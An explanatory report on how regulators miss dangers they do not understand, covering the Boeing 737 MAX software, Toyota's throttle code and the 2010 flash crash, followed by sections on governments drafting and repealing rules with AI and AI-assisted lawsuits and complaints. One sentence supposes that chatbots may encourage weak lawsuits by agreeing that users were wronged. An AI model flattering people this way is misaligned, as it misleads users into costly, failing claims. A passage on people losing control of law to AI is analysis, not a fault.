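Weak enforcement can also add to overseers' workload. In a 2022 assessment that the GAO describes, the IRS acknowledged that tax advisers may believe it checks partnerships less closely than corporations, and that this may have encouraged people to use partnerships to avoid tax they owe. If so, the low audit rate has caused some of the growth in partnerships that helps keep it low, and a lasting increase in audits could slow that growth. A few years of extra funding followed by deep cuts are unlikely to persuade tax advisers that the risk of an audit has changed.

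## What happened when overseers did not understand what they approved?

An overseer with enough staff and time can still miss a serious danger if it doesn't understand what it is reviewing. The US aviation regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding software that later contributed to two crashes. The road safety regulator struggled to judge whether software was making Toyota cars accelerate, and financial regulators needed months to explain why share prices had collapsed for a few minutes in May 2010. Outside experts, source code and better records eventually made it possible to answer much of what the overseers could not, but mostly after the harm was done. These questions were more tractable than detecting a rigged set of derivatives, which may be hopeless.

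### The software that pushed the nose down

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new plane. The engines had to sit further forward and higher up. This made the plane tend to pitch up further when its nose was already high, and in one test manoeuvre the control column did not resist the pilot's pull as smoothly as FAA rules required.

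Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Two sensors near the nose measured the angle at which the air met the plane, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A falsely steep reading could make MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally.

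In October 2018, a false reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same plane had developed the same fault the day before, but a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people on board died. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation, drawing on an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

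### A small change that grew

Boeing originally designed its MCAS software to operate only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots would rarely meet, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds, so that it could act in more ordinary flight, and roughly quadrupled the limit to 2.5 degrees.

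A few hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

The FAA also commissioned a review by experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing did not update some of its certification documents as MCAS changed. The FAA board that assessed pilot training also lacked full information about the software because MCAS had been removed from the draft manual.

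Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about MCAS many times, had called it new, and had shared its wider operating range. It also pointed out that FAA staff had watched the expanded version during test flights. The international reviewers concluded that the FAA had some knowledge of MCAS, but that the information had gone in fragments to groups that were not in contact. A draft FAA study after the first crash found that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from Boeing's safety assessment.

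The rules for modifying an approved plane made it harder to see how the parts of the design worked together. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to show that the changed parts of a design, and the parts they affect, meet the regulations, but it doesn't have to show this for the rest. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for separate changes but not for their cumulative effects. Airliners already had angle sensors and movable stabilisers, and the new danger came from connecting them in a way that let one faulty sensor move the stabiliser.

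The FAA's own data contained at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment, according to a CNN count cited by the House committee. Those reports would have been much more alarming to someone who knew that MCAS depended on a single sensor.

### What Boeing's staff knew

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing cited the result in internal documents for years but never reported it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required Boeing to do so.

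In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also adjusts the stabiliser. MCAS was technically part of speed trim, but minutes of their discussion show that they chose the description with cost and training in mind. A central aim of the 737 MAX programme was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to it without simulator training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concedes that it is difficult to know whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone by leaving out information about MCAS or simply showed poor judgement.

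Some of Boeing's own staff did not fully understand MCAS either. The chief project engineer approved it without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. In June 2016 an employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Yet Boeing had already built a safer version for a military refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

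Boeing had most of the relevant knowledge, but it was spread among people who had not combined it. If an FAA inspector had asked Boeing's most senior engineer on the project how MCAS worked, the engineer might have sincerely given a wrong answer.

### Certification by the manufacturer's employees

The FAA relies heavily on delegated oversight, in which the firm being overseen, or an auditor it pays, does part of the checking. Some Boeing employees serve as "authorized representatives", who decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the agency's rules. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

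The FAA had at first kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one in December 2016. It sent the other back for corrections, then delegated approval of that one in January 2017. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. It had also written 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the plane, but none specifically on MCAS.

Most aviation authorities delegate some approvals, which gives them access to far more expertise than they could employ. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that even a high level of delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. But a regulator has to know which parts of a design are dangerous before it can decide which approvals to keep, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to make that decision well.

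The FAA office that supervised Boeing was short of specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key technical features of the plane. The office had to certify parts of the design as well as supervise Boeing's representatives. More engineers with the right background might have noticed the gaps in the documents.

In December 2015, one of Boeing's representatives asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. He was supposed to protect the FAA's interests, but he had no specific duty to pass the concern on, and the FAA did not hear about it. The international reviewers also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were doing certification work for the FAA.

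Ignorance explains only part of what the FAA did. Its specialists objected to how the 737 MAX's rudder cable was protected and to a reduction in lightning protection on the Boeing 787, but their managers overruled them. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents did not expect the agency to address safety concerns. The House committee blames "regulatory capture", meaning that the agency had come to serve the industry's interests. With MCAS, though, missing knowledge mattered more, because the staff never had enough information to warn their managers.

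The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In November 2018, the FAA told pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved on its own, but did not mention MCAS. Even with a better understanding of the assessments, it grounded the plane only after the second crash.

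### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. A summary, the Office of Senator Cantwell's *Division V*, sets out several changes that address what went wrong with MCAS:

- Manufacturers have to tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and about other systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.
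- The FAA cannot delegate work on safety-critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- The FAA approves and removes the employees who act for it, and assigns them advisers from its own staff.
- Teams that include experts from agencies such as NASA and the Air Force advise the FAA on new large airliners.

The disclosure rule would probably have covered MCAS because the rule names that kind of system. A rule limited to systems the manufacturer rated as very dangerous might have excluded it, since Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical. The law also authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical staff, although Congress still had to provide the money.

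The law required the FAA to rewrite the Changed Product Rule to cover the combined effects of changes on the whole plane. The inspector general still lists an update to that rule as an open recommendation. Until the FAA completes it, protection against another MCAS depends more on the other new requirements, including safety assessments of significant changes.

The FAA approved design changes and new pilot training in November 2020, which let U.S. airlines resume 737 MAX flights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors. But the FAA's independence was in doubt even during this review. Senate Commerce Committee staff investigators concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure.

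The FAA has since returned some work to Boeing, saying in July 2026 that the company could again issue the final safety certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 planes (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Boeing and FAA inspectors had alternated weeks on these checks since the previous September, and the FAA said their findings were similar. This was a sensible test of the delegated work because it compared Boeing's results with the regulator's own. However, it concerned whether each finished plane was fit to fly. MCAS was a flaw in the approved design, so even a perfectly built 737 MAX would have had it.

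Design approval has become slow, at least for the 737 MAX family. The FAA approved the largest version, the MAX 10, in October 2026, after thousands of hours of test flights. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that Boeing once expected the first delivery in 2023 and now expects it in 2027. Technical problems caused some of the delay, so the delay does not measure how much longer a thorough review takes.

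### Toyota's throttle software

Under American road safety law, the overseer has less to approve because carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects after the cars are on sale. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal itself could stick. But some drivers reported sudden acceleration that neither fault seemed to explain. In many of these cars a computer read the position of the pedal and opened the throttle, so an electronic fault was a possible cause.

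NHTSA was poorly equipped to investigate it. Henry Waxman, who chaired the House committee investigating the matter, said in February 2010 that NHTSA officials had told his staff the agency had no software or electrical engineers. NHTSA asked NASA for help because its engineers had experience with software that must not fail.

NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code, tested the circuits and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. Their 2011 report, *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, found no electronic fault that explained the reports of dangerous high-speed acceleration. The engineers found that two particular faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a driver pressing the accelerator, but saw no sign in the repair data that this was happening on the road.

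They also warned that no realistic amount of testing could prove a system this complex free of such faults, and that finding none did not clear it. The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, nevertheless announced that the cars' electronics were not the cause. A regulator without its own software specialists can easily mistake experts' failure to find a fault for proof that none exists.

In a later lawsuit, other experts had more time to examine the code. A 2005 Toyota Camry had crashed in Oklahoma in 2007, killing a passenger and injuring the driver. The plaintiffs hired Michael Barr, a software engineer, who testified in 2013 that a memory error in the car's computer could stop a software task that controlled the throttle and ran several of the safety checks meant to catch a failure. When the plaintiffs' experts stopped that task in a test car, the throttle could stay open.

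Barr also testified that NASA had mistakenly believed the main processor's memory in the 2005 Camry had a form of error protection. If he was right, NASA still relied on the manufacturer for accurate information about the hardware, even though it had the source code. Inspectors who receive an AI model's code could face the same difficulty if they lack reliable information about how its developer uses it.

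The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could decide on further damages. Barr had shown how the software might fail, but he could not show that it had failed in that crash, since this kind of error may leave no trace. Toyota disputed his account, and few independent engineers could check it because the code remained confidential. Driver error probably caused many of the other incidents. NHTSA reported in August 2010 that data recorders showed no braking in 35 of 58 crashed cars, which suggests that some drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Barr argued that a software failure could also make the recorder's data wrong.

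### Five minutes of trading and five months of investigation

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes. Most of the market was back to normal prices by 3 p.m., within about twenty minutes. During this "flash crash", more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' value moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

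The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures, published their joint explanation on 30 September, almost five months later. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* focused on an investment firm that had used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.

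The program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. For example, if volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000 because the same contracts kept changing hands, the program would raise its sales from 900 a minute to 3,600, even though no new long-term buyers had arrived.

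CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, disputed the emphasis on this one seller. It said that the firm's orders were a small part of the day's trading and that the market had started to turn down before the firm placed them. In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he planned to cancel. The 2010 report had not identified him. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders, but his plea did not settle how much they had affected prices that afternoon.

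Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records that identified the trading account behind each futures trade. They concluded that high-speed traders had made the crash worse but had not started it. These records existed because the futures all traded on one exchange. Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, whose records differed in format and often did not name the customer. The SEC's staff had to collect and match those records to reconstruct what had happened. Many more analysts could have matched them faster but could not have recovered details that nobody had recorded.

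### Building the missing record

The market had collapsed in minutes, and within three weeks the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a record of every order for American shares and listed options from when a customer placed it until a broker carried it out, changed it or cancelled it. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. Brokers began to report their trades in 2020. The last major stage, the reporting of customer information, took effect in 2024, 14 years after the crash.

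The scale of the database and the delegation of the work both partly explain this. The SEC made the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body design, build and run the system together. They had to agree on a plan, replaced their first contractor in 2019 after missed deadlines, and disagreed with brokers about who should pay.

By 2025 the database was working, but its funding and contents were still in dispute. That February the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report customers' names, addresses and years of birth because of privacy and security concerns. In July a federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement, which had let exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. Investigators can still use coded identifiers to link one customer's orders across brokers, but need another step to identify the customer.

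The audit trail also leaves out futures, because a different agency oversees them. The 2010 report centred on a large sale of futures, so investigators of a similar crash today would still have to combine the audit trail with that agency's records.

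## Will AI make governments write more rules, or fewer?

Drafting a rule can be the quick part, as it was with the SEC's audit trail. AI makes drafting even quicker, and governments have begun to use it to write new rules and to find old ones they could repeal. AI will probably help each government do more of what it already wants, which for most governments has usually meant adding rules.

### Demand for detailed laws

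Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that American legislators want more detailed laws than they have the staff to write, and that AI will supply them. Part of the demand comes from divided government, in which the president's party does not control both houses of Congress. A Congress that distrusts the president writes out the details itself so that it leaves little to the judgement of executive agencies. Between 1900 and 1970 there were 27 periods of unified government and seven of divided government. Since then, counting the Congress that began in January 2025, there have been eight unified and 20 divided.

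In June 2024 the Supreme Court gave Congress another reason to write detailed laws when it overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now interpret the statute themselves, so if Congress wants an agency to have a power, it is safer to grant it expressly or to write the policy into the law. The ruling doesn't force Congress to write more detail, though. Granting a power may take only a sentence, and Sanders and Schneier concede that members of Congress often prefer to stay vague and let others make the hard choices.

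AI can draft laws on subjects as different as crop machinery and street lighting, drawing on thousands of pages of existing law. This may matter most in state legislatures. Research that Sanders and Schneier cite found that the legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most text from other states and from lobbyists. With AI, a part-time legislator could write an original bill instead, but a lobbyist could also offer many more drafts.

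Their best evidence about divided government comes from Shaffer's *Power in Text* (2020), which found that significant laws passed under it were 65% more complex than those passed under unified government. Shaffer used software to analyse almost all American federal laws from 1993 to 2014. The software identified the public bodies in each section of a law, such as departments or congressional committees, and linked every pair that appeared in the same section. The complexity score is the average number of links per body, not a measure of length. A law scores 3 if its four bodies all appear in one section, because each has three links, but zero if they appear in four separate sections.

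A high score therefore suggests that many bodies have to consult, report to or approve one another. These requirements slow down carrying out a law but give outsiders more chances to object.

The 65% applies only to the roughly 18% of laws mentioned in the *CQ Almanac*, a yearly review of Congress. Among everyday laws, Shaffer found no clear difference between divided and unified government. Earlier researchers had mostly missed this because they coded laws by hand and studied only the famous ones. For *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law*, for example, Farhang and Yaver read some 24,000 pages to cover 366 laws.

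Shaffer attributes the difference to the effort it takes to design a complicated arrangement. Someone has to research the existing rules, consult agencies and interest groups, and work out how to get officials to cooperate. Lawmakers make that effort only on issues their voters or powerful supporters care about. AI makes the research and drafting much easier, so if Shaffer is right, a suspicious Congress could start to put the same safeguards into everyday laws. The data end in 2014, so they cannot show whether this has begun.

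However, most bills stall for reasons other than drafting. A bill also needs votes and time for debate, and AI does little to provide either. Because Congress passes so few laws, legislators and lobbyists try to add their own provisions to each major bill. AI is therefore more likely to make federal laws longer than more numerous.

AI could also add to the work of passing rules. Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights*, describe growing use of AI to draft amendments and warn that someone could use it to produce a flood of them. They point out that Italy's parliament often approves amendments in batches, with no compulsory assessment of their effects. Even if all the extra amendments failed, the parliament's staff would still have to process them.

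### When complying becomes cheap

Governments hold back from some rules because firms complain, often with reason, about the cost of complying. Ohm (2025), a law professor, expects in *Toward Compliance Zero* that AI will remove most of this objection by cutting the cost of work such as interpreting rules, assessing risks, keeping records and writing reports. He goes through the requirements of the EU's AI Act, his main example, and argues that AI could do some or all of the work each one involves.

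Suppose a safety rule would bring $120 million in benefits but cost firms $100 million for new equipment and $40 million for paperwork. The total cost of $140 million exceeds the benefits, so a government that compares them should reject the rule. If AI does the paperwork for almost nothing, the cost falls to about $100 million and the rule is worth adopting.

Ohm's definition of compliance cost leaves out the equipment, which still costs $100 million. He also expects AI to help less with ambiguous rules and with rules that require people to meet, such as for a company board's review. The effect should be strongest for rules that mainly require firms to produce information. Those rules also give regulators the most to read, so cheaper compliance could increase the implementation burden while reducing firms' work. Ohm doesn't estimate how many rules governments have rejected because of paperwork,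 so it is hard to say how many more they would adopt.

A trial court in Hamburg has already reasoned that AI can increase what the law requires of people. German copyright law lets website owners opt out of some automated copying, but the opt-out must be "machine readable". Much of the expert commentary had focused on a standard file that lists which pages web-crawling programs should avoid. The court thought that ordinary sentences in a site's terms of service could be enough, because AI can now read them. On this reasoning, people who copy websites can face greater duties without a new statute, because the technology for meeting those duties has improved.

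Ohm welcomes cheap compliance but worries that lawmakers will take advantage of it. If lawmakers know that machines will handle compliance, they have less reason to keep a law simple enough for people to understand.

### Governments that draft with AI

In 2023, councillors in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed an ordinance about water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. National governments have since made much larger plans, but have carried out only parts of them.

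The news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. At a demonstration the previous month, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the writing. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." He wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

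When the presenter tried it, Gemini produced a document that resembled a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. A better model could fix that, but it would be harder to replace the people who check the drafts. Since Donald Trump returned to office, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the FAA, which was still unpublished at the time. Zerzan presented the department as the leader of a wider federal effort, but two of the administration's technology officials were sceptical, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

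*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) recommends that agencies treat AI like a diligent junior employee and generate no more text than their staff can properly review. It also advises against using AI where checking an answer takes as long as working it out. For example, a lawyer can easily check whether a draft rule fits one court decision, but not whether it fits every relevant decision.

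The need to check rules limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a team spends 300 hours writing a rule and 200 hours checking the law and evidence behind it. If AI does all the writing, the team can produce two and a half times as many rules in the same time. To produce more than that, it has to hire people, find a quicker way to check, or check less. The phrase "good enough" suggests less checking. But the courts may push agencies to check more. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that former officials warn judges could overturn rules made with AI.

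The United Arab Emirates has gone further in making AI part of its official lawmaking. Its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office on 14 April 2025, according to Al Khawaldeh (2025), in *UAE to become first country to utilise AI in writing laws*. The office's planned system would map all national legislation, track the daily effects of laws and suggest changes to them, as Middle East AI News reports in *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*. The government expected to issue legislation up to 70% faster, which could lead to more laws or just to shorter waits for the same ones.

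The government's next major document put less emphasis on speed. In January 2026 the government presented a white paper written with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC (Middle East AI News, *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the paper ranks clear and coherent legislation above "faster law" and provides for human oversight. The Cabinet has approved the office, but much of the system the white paper describes is still a plan.

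### AI tools that find rules to repeal

AI can also read a whole rulebook and pick out provisions that are obsolete, duplicated or in conflict with a statute. Officials can do this by hand, but it takes so long that they often give up.

Ohio has used an AI tool on its regulations since 2020. The Pioneer Institute's *Using AI to Reduce State Regulations*, a post from a think tank that favours deregulation, reports that the tool has flagged about 900 obsolete rules and 2 million words for review. Officials decide what to repeal. The state's code recently exceeded 17 million words, and Ohio is on track to remove about 5 million of them.

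The estimated saving over a decade is $44 million and 58,000 staff hours, or the working time of about three full-time employees. If the estimate is right, nearly a third of the text created very little work. Obsolete rules are the easiest to find and the least controversial to repeal, but inspectors had probably already stopped enforcing many of them.

Virginia cut its regulatory requirements by about 27%, saving an estimated $1.2 billion a year, through a manual review that took several years. It adopted AI only in 2025, to review all its executive agencies' regulations. The new tools compare each regulation with the law that authorises it and with other states' approaches. They also scan outside documents that the regulations make binding. These documents, many of them behind paywalls, contain about 240,000 of Virginia's roughly 335,000 requirements, so a business may have to pay to read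 a rule it must obey.

San Francisco's review was more directly useful to public bodies. The city and Stanford Law School's RegLab built a tool that searched about 16 million words of municipal code for reports that city departments had to produce. It found hundreds of outdated or duplicate requirements, and the city drew up an ordinance to delete or merge 174 of them. Dropping a report saves staff time, but someone had to check the ordinance, which ran to 351 pages, about two for each requirement. Texas has announced a similar review, starting with its rules on occupational licences.

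The most ambitious plan was the Trump administration's, which aimed to eliminate half of all federal rules by January 2026. Its Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, used AI to help. *FAR from the APA*, an article on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, describes SweetREX, an AI tool named after its creator, a third-year economics undergraduate. DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations and reportedly to write all the deregulatory rules at the federal consumer finance agency. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the plan, the tool could also select rules to repeal, analyse public comments and draft the final repeal. Each agency would decide whether a person had to approve the result.

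The administration did not get close to its goal. The Code of Federal Regulations still has more than 180,000 pages. Finding rules to cut was a small part of the task. An agency also has to explain each repeal, consider comments and defend its decision in court.

These checks are worth having because an AI review can go wrong without anyone noticing. Rangone and Megale give the example of an algorithm that counts obligations but ignores the provisions that remove or limit them. They also warn that an error could lead a government to repeal a rule that protects people from discrimination. A mistaken repeal may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt, whereas the firms that have to follow a bad new rule will complain about it.

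AI also doesn't change the incentives that make rules accumulate. Gratton and colleagues theorize that politicians leave bad laws in place because voters give them no credit for repealing them. Leaders in Ohio and Virginia had made cutting regulation a cause, but a government without that motive can use the same software to write more rules.

The federal counts so far cannot distinguish the effect of AI from that of politics. Agencies issued few final rules in 2025, but a new administration had just taken office, had promised to deregulate, and had cut the staff who write rules, any of which could have affected the count. A fairer test would compare offices that adopted AI drafting with similar offices that had not, before and after the change, as Kaplaner and colleagues did in their study of the EPA's regional offices.

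### Laws that people cannot follow

The number of rules may matter less than whether people can still understand them. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers a future in which AI agents outperform people at most tasks and write, interpret and enforce the law. These agents could change rules so quickly that people would not know what the law was at any given time. They could also decide cases by reasoning that people cannot follow, and require the impossible of people, such as taking precautions against more risks than anyone could comprehend.

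Kolt also draws on a broader argument that people could lose control of the law without anyone taking it from them. People now write, interpret and enforce laws, and at each stage they can use their judgement or refuse to go along. But AI is cheaper and faster, so governments have good reasons to hand these tasks to it, especially if rival countries are doing so. Politicians might still vote on every law while relying on AI to tell them what to pass, how to word it and what the law already says. Laws could gradually become better suited to machines than to people, until citizens could not deal with the legal system without AI.

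One could reply that hardly anyone reads statutes even now. US federal rules would take years to read, and legislators vote on bills too long for any one of them to understand fully. Most people learn what the law requires from a form, an employer, an accountant or a lawyer.

The law works today without ordinary people reading it because someone can read the part that matters. A tenant who has never seen the housing code can find a lawyer who has, and a judge who rules against her has to explain why. AI-written law could work the same way, even if ordinary people never read it. But if the lawyer and the judge also depend on a machine whose reasoning they cannot follow, nobody will understand enough to notice when it is wrong.

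How much AI speeds up rulemaking depends more on procedure than on how fast AI can write. An American agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider comments before it changes a rule, even if the draft took only 20 minutes. The risk is that governments will shorten these steps because they seem slow compared with the drafting.

Unintelligible reasoning is a more distant danger, since today's models draft laws in ordinary language, but a milder version of the problem already exists. The presenter at the Department of Transportation reportedly said that most of what goes into the introductions to its rules, where an agency explains its decisions, is "word salad" that Gemini could write. If officials choose a rule first and AI then writes the reasons, a court reviewing the rule may be examining a perfectly clear explanation that played no part in the decision.

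Laws could become impossible to follow sooner than Kolt's scenario suggests. If courts expect people to do whatever current AI can do, as the Hamburg court's reasoning implies, those without it may be unable to comply. Stricter enforcement would make this worse. People can live with laws they have never read partly because officials miss or ignore most minor breaches. Kolt warns that AI could let governments detect and punish every breach, in which case a longer rulebook would affect people much more than it does now.

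AI can also make the law easier to understand, by summarising bills and answering questions about them. In 2024 the office of the clerk of the US House of Representatives began using AI to help show how new legislation would relate to existing law. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may get a useful answer from a chatbot. But Kolt points out that agents for many legal tasks are likely to be built on a handful of underlying models, so their errors may coincide. If a legislator drafts a rule with one of these models, a regulator checks it with the same model and a citizen asks that model what the rule means, all three could make the same mistake.

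## How much has AI added to the submissions that public bodies must handle?

People can ask chatbots to draft lawsuits, complaints and objections, which public bodies then have to handle. Submissions have risen sharply at several institutions since ChatGPT was released in November 2022. AI probably caused a good part of the increase in American courts. Consumer complaints have grown even faster, but AI's role there is less clear because they had nearly tripled before ChatGPT existed.

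### Lawsuits without lawyers

A person can sue in an American federal court without a lawyer, or "pro se", but has to write a complaint, which opens the case and sets out its facts and legal basis. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases from these courts between 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33% of the cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% afterwards. Their share was 22.3% by the last quarter of the data.

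The total number of cases rose only 2.9%, from an average of 36,697 a quarter before ChatGPT's release to 37,765 after it. But self-represented plaintiffs filed 55% more cases, while lawyers filed 3% fewer. Cases without a lawyer tend to be more work for the court, because judges have to read the plaintiff's papers generously and often give guidance that a lawyer would otherwise provide. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted the entries in court records, such as motions, responses and orders. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT.

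The growth has continued. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that self-represented people filed about 23,000 federal suits a year between 2005 and 2022. They filed 41,490 in 2025 and had already filed 29,323 in 2026 by May.

Cohen-Sasson collected 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in the two categories of case where their share had risen most, and scored each on three features of AI-written prose: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and words typical of chatbots. Some complaints from before ChatGPT's release also scored highly, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted their share. After this correction, 13.9% of free-form complaints written since the release showed signs of AI drafting, compared with 4.3% of complaints on the courts' standard forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose.

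The flagged free-form complaints looked more professional than the others from the same period, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4. Yet courts dismissed 61.1% of them, against 53.6% of the others. Among cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side, plaintiffs won three of 47 with flagged complaints and 28 of 333 with unflagged ones, too few wins to show a difference between the groups. The dismissal rates could change, because they cover only finished cases and many recent ones are still open.

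Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may be better at adding citations than at assembling the facts that make a claim plausible. AI may also lead people to file weaker cases, perhaps by agreeing that they have been wronged. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Did AI cause the surge?

ChatGPT became available across the United States at once, so researchers have no courts without it to compare against. Still, the timing points towards AI. The self-represented share was rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and by about three points a year afterwards. Changes in the mix of cases and districts explain part of the rise, but most of it remains after Cohen-Sasson adjusts for them and for the pandemic. The rise was also gradual, which fits a tool that people learned about over time.

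Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. Household debt has grown, and the federal government cut back enforcement in 2025, which left more people to sue for themselves. Debt fits Cohen-Sasson's figures less well, because they count people who bring cases, and debtors are usually the ones being sued. The cutback could explain some of the jump in 2025 but not the growth in the two years before it.

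Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 complaints and found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law also distrusts this detector. Such detectors sometimes flag human writing, and the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for this one did not include legal documents. But in a direct test on legal documents, it flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. It probably misses some AI text that people have reworded, so the true share may be higher.

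Researchers have detected too little AI drafting to account for the whole rise. About 35% of the self-represented cases since ChatGPT's release are above the number that the old average would give. With standard forms included, Cohen-Sasson found signs of AI in a net 9.8% of the sampled complaints. The rest of the increase may come from people who asked AI for advice or rewrote its drafts, or from causes unrelated to AI.

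### Complaints about credit reports

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, takes complaints about financial companies and passes most of them to the company for a reply. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,657,600 complaints in 2023, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025, a fourfold rise in two years. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 complaints. Most credit reporting complaints concern Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three big credit bureaus, which keep records of how people borrow and repay.

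AI cannot have started this growth, since complaints had already risen from 352,400 in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) points to credit repair firms, which file complaints for their customers, and to people who give credit advice on social media. It lists AI as a further complication. The count also overstates the number of people complaining, because one website session can produce separate complaints about up to four companies.

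*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the wording of 687,241 complaints to estimate that AI had written or substantially changed about 15.3% of the text by August 2023 and 17.7% by August 2024. The share had almost stopped growing while the number of complaints was doubling. If the 17.7% share applied to all complaints in 2024, AI would have helped with about 560,000 of them, well below that year's increase of 1.5 million.

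That comparison is rough because the sample contains fewer than half as many complaints as the CFPB received in 2023 alone, and newer chatbots' writing may be harder to recognise. The estimate also stops before 2025, when complaints doubled again.

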